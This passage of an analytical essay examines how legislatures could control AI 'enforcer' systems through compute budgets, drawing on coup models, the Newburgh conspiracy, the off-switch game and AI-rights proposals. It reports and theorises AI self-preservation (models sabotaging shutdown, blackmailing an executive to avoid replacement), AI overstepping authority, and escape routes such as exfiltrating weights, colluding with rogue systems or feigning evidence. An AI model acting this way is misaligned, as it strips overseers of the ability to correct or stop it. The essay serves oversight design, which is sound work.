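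Acemoglu and his co-authors also find that soldiers are easier to control when the country needs them against foreign enemies, since a government that needs an army has a reason to keep paying it. Likewise, enforcers that are too necessary to cut have less reason to rebel. But a purse-holder that has lined up a replacement no longer needs its enforcers, which puts it in the position of the new democracy. The enforcers are then most likely to rebel when they receive their last grant.

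The part of the model about pay applies less well to AI enforcers. Nobody knows whether an enforcer would value compute as a soldier values wages. In *Governing AI Agents*, Noam Kolt doubts that the usual ways of designing incentives will work on AI agents whose decisions people can't interpret. An enforcer could also use its compute to revolt. If extra chips raised the chance of a successful revolt from 10% to 15%, the pay needed to keep the enforcer obedient in the example would rise from 8.1 to 12.15, more than the state could afford. Whoever holds the budget therefore shouldn't try to buy loyalty with larger grants of compute.

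### A rebel army still has to face the enemy

McMahon and Slantchev think the dilemma is overstated. An army that overthrows its government inherits the government's enemies, as Mali's did in 2012, when the Tuareg rebellion continued after the coup. A general who expects a hard war therefore has less to gain from taking over.

In their model, a force's strength is its resources multiplied by its commander's competence. A force of strength S overthrows a ruler, whose own guard has strength 1, with probability S/(S + 1). It defeats an outside threat of size T with probability S/(S + T). If a coup costs the general c, and loyalty gives him a benefit b on a scale where ruling is worth 1, he stays loyal when

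T ≥ (S/c) × (S/(S + 1) − b − c)

The table uses the values from the paper's graphs, where b is 0.25 and c is 0.30.

| Strength of the force | Chance that a coup succeeds | Smallest outside threat that keeps it loyal |
|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | 55% | None needed |
| 2 | 67% | 0.8 |
| 3 | 75% | 2.0 |
| 4 | 80% | 3.3 |

A ruler who knows the size of the threat can always prevent a coup by limiting the force, though this sometimes weakens the defence. If only the general knows, the ruler has to choose the size of the force without that information. If she prepares for a threat of 4 by building a force of strength 4, and the real threat is 1, the general rebels. If she prepares for a threat of 1, she has to limit the force to about 2.2 to keep it loyal. That force would beat a threat of 4 only 35% of the time, compared with 50% for the larger force.

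Other researchers have found that coups are less common during wars and crises. This fits McMahon and Slantchev's argument, but they acknowledge that those researchers explain the pattern differently, for example by saying that an army at war has fewer opportunities for a coup.

The lesson about information is the more useful one for AI enforcers, because they write many of the threat reports. An exaggerated report leads the purse-holder to fund a larger force when the threat that was supposed to keep that force loyal isn't there. Independent threat estimates from banks and insurers therefore protect the purse-holder from revolt as well as waste.

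The reassuring part of the argument is weaker, because an outside enemy restrains only a rebel that it would also attack. A general who takes over a country has to defend it, but an enforcer that escapes to rented chips doesn't have to defend any banks. It might also come to terms with the rogue systems it was hunting, which is the collusion Hendrycks feared.

According to the paper's online *Appendix C*, a general who was loyal during a war may not be loyal after winning it, so an insecure ruler has a reason to let some enemies survive. Similarly, a force of enforcers that had just cleared a country's networks of rogue AI would be at its strongest and face the least outside threat just when the legislature wanted to shrink it.

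Chip licences should help here because they raise the cost of a revolt, c. If c rises from 0.30 to 0.50, a force of strength 4 stays loyal when the threat is above 0.4, rather than only when it reaches 3.3. McMahon and Slantchev also conclude that a ruler should hire the most competent general available and give him fewer resources, because the ruler has to pay only for the resources. Applying that advice to AI enforcers is risky, since competence in their model only wins battles, whereas a more capable AI may also be better at deceiving its inspectors or getting round its licences.

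### The unpaid officers at Newburgh

In early 1783 a group of American officers showed that withholding money can create the danger it is supposed to prevent. The Continental Congress couldn't levy taxes and depended on voluntary payments from the states, which became more reluctant to pay as the British threat faded. In 1780 Congress had promised retired soldiers half pay, but by 1783 the states still hadn't supplied the money, according to Mount Vernon's *Newburgh Conspiracy*.

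On 10 March an anonymous address by Major John Armstrong circulated in the camp at Newburgh, New York. He urged the officers to "carry your appeal from the justice to the fears of government". In the text published by Teaching American History as *The Newburgh Address*, he proposed telling Congress that the army would keep its weapons if peace came, and would withdraw to "some unsettled country" if the war went on. He also told the officers to act immediately, because their threats would have no force once they had disbanded.

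Armstrong's second threat does not require a coup. Paine's *Reframing the Guardianship Dilemma* argues that armies can betray a ruler by failing to defend him, and that competent armies are tempted to do so because they often survive the change of regime. For AI enforcers, this would mean standing aside during an attack, which is much harder to prove than a break-in.

George Washington defused the crisis by addressing the officers on 15 March. Three days later he wrote to Congressman Joseph Jones that the storm had passed but that the army's requests still needed settling, and he stressed how hard the officers' present needs pressed on them (*Letter from George Washington to Joseph Jones*, 1783). On 22 March the Continental Congress offered five years' full pay, in money or in securities at 6% interest, instead of half pay for life. The officers accepted, ending any threat of a coup, according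 to a history of the Continental Army reposted by History Carper (1982). However, Congress had no lump sum to give them, and Macmillan's *The War Debt and the Newburgh Conspiracy* records that they received certificates that quickly lost value.

Historians still disagree about whether anyone at Newburgh planned a coup. Politicians in Philadelphia who wanted Congress to have the power to tax had tried to frighten it into paying the army by stoking the soldiers' anger. An agency that wanted a larger budget could use its AI enforcers in the same way, so some of the resistance to a cut may come from people.

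Congress broke its promise to its officers because it had no money, not to punish them, so Newburgh is a better warning about unreliable funding than about cuts for misconduct. To an AI enforcer, though, a renewal that fails because of a clerk's mistake may look the same as a punishment. The purse-holder should tell enforcers in advance what happens after a missed renewal, and follow that procedure.

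The officers at Newburgh also kept their weapons when their pay stopped, whereas AI enforcers lose their means of fighting along with their compute, so they would have to resist before their licences ran out. With three-day licences and one stored spare, they would have up to six days to do so, and a public debate about the cut could give them weeks of warning. The purse-holder can shorten this dangerous period by withdrawing the enforcers' network credentials and freezing the number of copies before the debate begins. This would penalise honest enforcers too, but it would be easy to reverse.

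### The off-switch game

So far the enforcers have obeyed only because they had nothing to gain by disobeying. Some AI researchers hope to build systems that would want people to be able to stop them. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) sets out the best-known argument. In it, a robot can act, switch itself off, or wait and let a human decide whether to switch it off. The robot wants what the human wants but isn't sure what that is.

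Let U be the value of the action to the human. Acting immediately is worth the average of U, written E[U], and switching off is worth 0. If the robot waits, a rational human allows the action when U is positive and stops it otherwise, so waiting is worth E[max(U, 0)]. That is never less than either alternative, and it is more whenever the robot thinks U could be either positive or negative. The robot benefits from the off switch because the human's decision gives it information it didn't have.

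Suppose an enforcer thinks that continuing its work has a 60% chance of being worth 10 to people and a 40% chance of being worth -10. Continuing without asking is worth 2 on average. Letting people decide is worth 6, because they would stop it in the bad cases.

But people make mistakes. If the stakes are equal on both sides, an enforcer that leans towards continuing should defer only when humans are less likely to be wrong than it is. If it is 60% sure, it should defer to any judge who errs less than 40% of the time. If it is 95% sure, it should defer only to a judge who errs less than 5% of the time, so it would reject inspectors who are right in 90% of cases. If it is completely certain, it gains nothing by waiting even for a perfect judge, and any chance of human error is enough to make it resist.

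This is a poor fit for enforcers, which a developer would probably train to be confident. A system that hesitated over each intrusion would be useless against a fast attack. Critics of the game add that the uncertainty that makes a system defer should shrink as it learns what people want. Carey (2017) showed in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* that the incentive can also fail when programmers give the system a mistaken model of human preferences.

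The original game also assumes that the human sees everything that matters. Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2024) dropped this assumption in *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, and found that an AI that knows things the human doesn't may avoid shutdown even when the human is perfectly rational and shares its goal. An enforcer usually knows more about an attack than its funders do. It could have good reason to think that they would change their minds if they saw its evidence, but a badly behaved enforcer could falsely claim to have such evidence.

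The game is still useful as a design target. A developer could train enforcers to treat a cut as a decision outside their competence, whatever they believe about the threat. That is a stronger requirement than uncertainty, and experiments would have to test whether enforcers still meet it after training for a demanding job.

### What tests of current models have found

In 2025 Palisade Research, a non-profit that studies dangerous AI capabilities, gave language models simple maths problems and warned them that the computer would shut down before they had finished. In an early round, OpenAI's o3 interfered with the shutdown in 7 of 100 runs when instructed to allow it, and in 79 of 100 without that instruction. The full study, *Shutdown Resistance in Large Language Models*, covered 13 models and more than 100,000 runs. Some models never resisted, while the highest rate for any combination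 of model and instructions was 97%.

Rajamanoharan and Nanda, at Google DeepMind, thought the models were confused about their orders. The models had instructions to finish the problems and also to allow a shutdown that made finishing impossible. When the researchers told them that allowing the shutdown took priority, the models stopped resisting. Palisade then tried clearer instructions, and a few models, including o3 and Grok 4, still sometimes interfered with the shutdown. It also found that models resisted more often when told they would never run again.

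If Rajamanoharan and Nanda are mostly right, the models put the task first and weren't trying to survive. This is only mildly comforting, because an enforcer's task is to keep attackers out and a cut would stop it from doing so. The conflict that the experimenters created with maths problems is therefore built into the job. On this evidence, clear orders about which duty comes first would help a good deal, but even a very low rate of resistance may be too high. If each of 125 running copies had an independent 1% chance of resisting, there would be about a 72% chance that at least one did, and one copy is enough to send the weights somewhere else.

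Anthropic tested a more dramatic conflict in *Agentic Misalignment* (2025) by giving 16 models from several companies control of a fictional company's email. In one version, the model learned that an executive planned to replace it and was having an affair. Claude Opus 4 tried to blackmail him in 96% of runs, and several rivals did so in about 80%. Telling the models not to do such things lowered the rate but did not eliminate it.

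The researchers had deliberately left the models few other ways to avoid replacement, and said they had seen no such behaviour in real use. It is also unclear whether the models took the story seriously. Claude Opus 4 resorted to blackmail in 55% of the runs in which it said the situation was real, and in 6.5% of those in which it said it was a test. The models may behave worse when they think the stakes are real, or they may have been playing a part the story had set up for them.

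Summerfield and colleagues at the UK's AI Security Institute made the broader criticism in *Lessons from a Chimp* (2025). They compared research on scheming AI to 1970s attempts to teach apes language, in which enthusiastic researchers relied on anecdotes, lacked proper controls and credited the animals with human motives. They did not deny the risk, but wanted experiments that could distinguish an AI with a goal from one following a suggestive prompt.

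The worry that AI enforcers would exceed their authority became harder to dismiss in 2026, when OpenAI agents went far beyond theirs and broke into Hugging Face, though no researcher had staged a story about replacing them. But the agents were pursuing a task, and OpenAI later managed to stop its most capable models for 11 days. There is much more evidence that AIs exceed their authority than that they resist being stopped. Whoever holds the budget should expect enforcers to overstep while funded, and should treat resistance to a cut as less likely but plausible enough to plan for.

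### The case for letting AIs own things

Peter Salib and Simon Goldstein, two of the three scholars behind the A-corp, think total dependence makes conflict more likely. In *AI Rights for Human Safety* (2024), they consider an AI whose goals differ from people's. Humans can switch it off or retrain it at any time, and it can't own anything or hold anyone to a promise. Because it does badly if it waits, it has a reason to strike first. Humans know this, which gives them a reason to strike first too.

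The situation is a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by attacking, no matter what the other does. Suppose peace is worth 3 to each side, a surprise attack gives 5 to the attacker and 0 to the victim, and a mutual attack gives each side 1. Both sides then attack and get 1 each instead of 3.

Salib and Goldstein would change the payoffs by giving AIs the right to own property, make contracts and sue for damage. Both sides could then trade, and would lose the gains from all future trade if they fought. If those gains are worth another 3 to each side, peace is worth 6 and a surprise attack is still worth 5. Neither side would then want to attack a peaceful partner, but a side that expects an attack would still rather strike first.

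Salib and Goldstein put trade ahead of a bare right not to be switched off, because such a right only burdens humans, who would drop it when it became inconvenient. A contract gives both sides a reason to honour it each time, so trust can build up through small exchanges. The main attraction of this approach is that it doesn't depend on solving the technical problem of giving AIs the right goals. It needs only an AI that would rather trade than fight, whereas the off-switch game needs one that wants what people want.

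This argument poses a problem for the budget proposal when applied to enforcers. A force that owns nothing, earns nothing and will cease to exist the next time its budget is refused has nothing to lose by resisting. McMahon and Slantchev's model supports the same conclusion, since rulers in it do best with generals from groups that already benefit from the existing order. In their appendix, they suggest creating such a group where none exists, as President Hosni Mubarak did by giving Egypt's officers economic privileges.

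But those privileges also gave Egypt's army businesses of its own, and a force with its own income is harder to defund. Enforcers who own property have less to fear from a cut, so they have less reason to resist one, but the threat of a cut also has less influence on their behavior. Salib and Goldstein mainly have in mind AIs that work in the economy, where fines or lost customers can replace budget cuts as punishment, but neither works well on a police force.

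Trade also has to stay worthwhile for the enforcers. Economists can show that a stronger party may gain by trading even with someone worse at everything, because its own time is limited. Enforcers that could easily copy themselves and take what they wanted might gain less from trade than from theft.

The two sides disagree less than they seem to, because what matters is whether the property would keep its value after a revolt. Chips in the enforcers' own data centre would be worth more to them after a break with their funders, while money that a court holds for them and releases only for approved purposes would be worth nothing. A purse-holder could offer property of the court-held kind, such as a sum that goes to a cause of the enforcers' choice if they pass five years of audits. Nobody knows whether an AI would value that, but it would cost little to try and wouldn't give the enforcers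 any computing power.

### Guaranteed storage

A more modest offer is to promise enforcers that a cut will never mean deletion. The purse-holder would stop running them but keep their weights, and might also promise to consider running them again when it was safe. If a model takes up two terabytes and storage costs two cents per gigabyte a month, keeping it costs about $480 a year.

Acemoglu and his co-authors' formula shows why this might help. Soldiers are tempted to stage a coup by the gap between life under military rule and life after the army. If an ordinary worker's income rises from 1 to 5, the pay needed to prevent a coup in the earlier example falls from 8.1 to 4.5. The model treats failed plotters the same as loyal soldiers. If failed plotters got nothing and loyal soldiers still got the ordinary income of 1, the pay needed would fall to zero. The storage promise should therefore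 cover only enforcers that accept the cut, though auditors may want to keep the weights of the others as evidence.

Anthropic made a promise of this kind in November 2025, partly for safety reasons. It committed to preserving the weights of every model it releases publicly for at least as long as the company exists. It cited tests in which some Claude models had acted badly when they faced replacement, and hoped that a gentler retirement would make this less likely. This is a reasonable precaution, but there is no good evidence yet that it changes how models behave under pressure.

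Storage would mean little to an enforcer that cares only about its job, because the job would still be left undone. Evidence that another force will guard the banks might reassure it, so the spare supplier that makes a cut feasible for humans may also give the enforcers less reason to resist. Whoever controls the budget would have to show them the replacement working, which means telling them about the cut before it happens.

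The promise also has to be believable, and a legislature that has just caught its enforcers in serious misconduct will be tempted to delete them. A court or an independent archive could hold the weights, so that neither the legislature nor the operator could destroy them on its own. The archive would need strong security, because thieves would know where to find a copy of a model trained to break into computers. It should store the weights encrypted, offline and away from any chips able to run them, and divide the decryption key among several people who don't work for the enforcers' operator.
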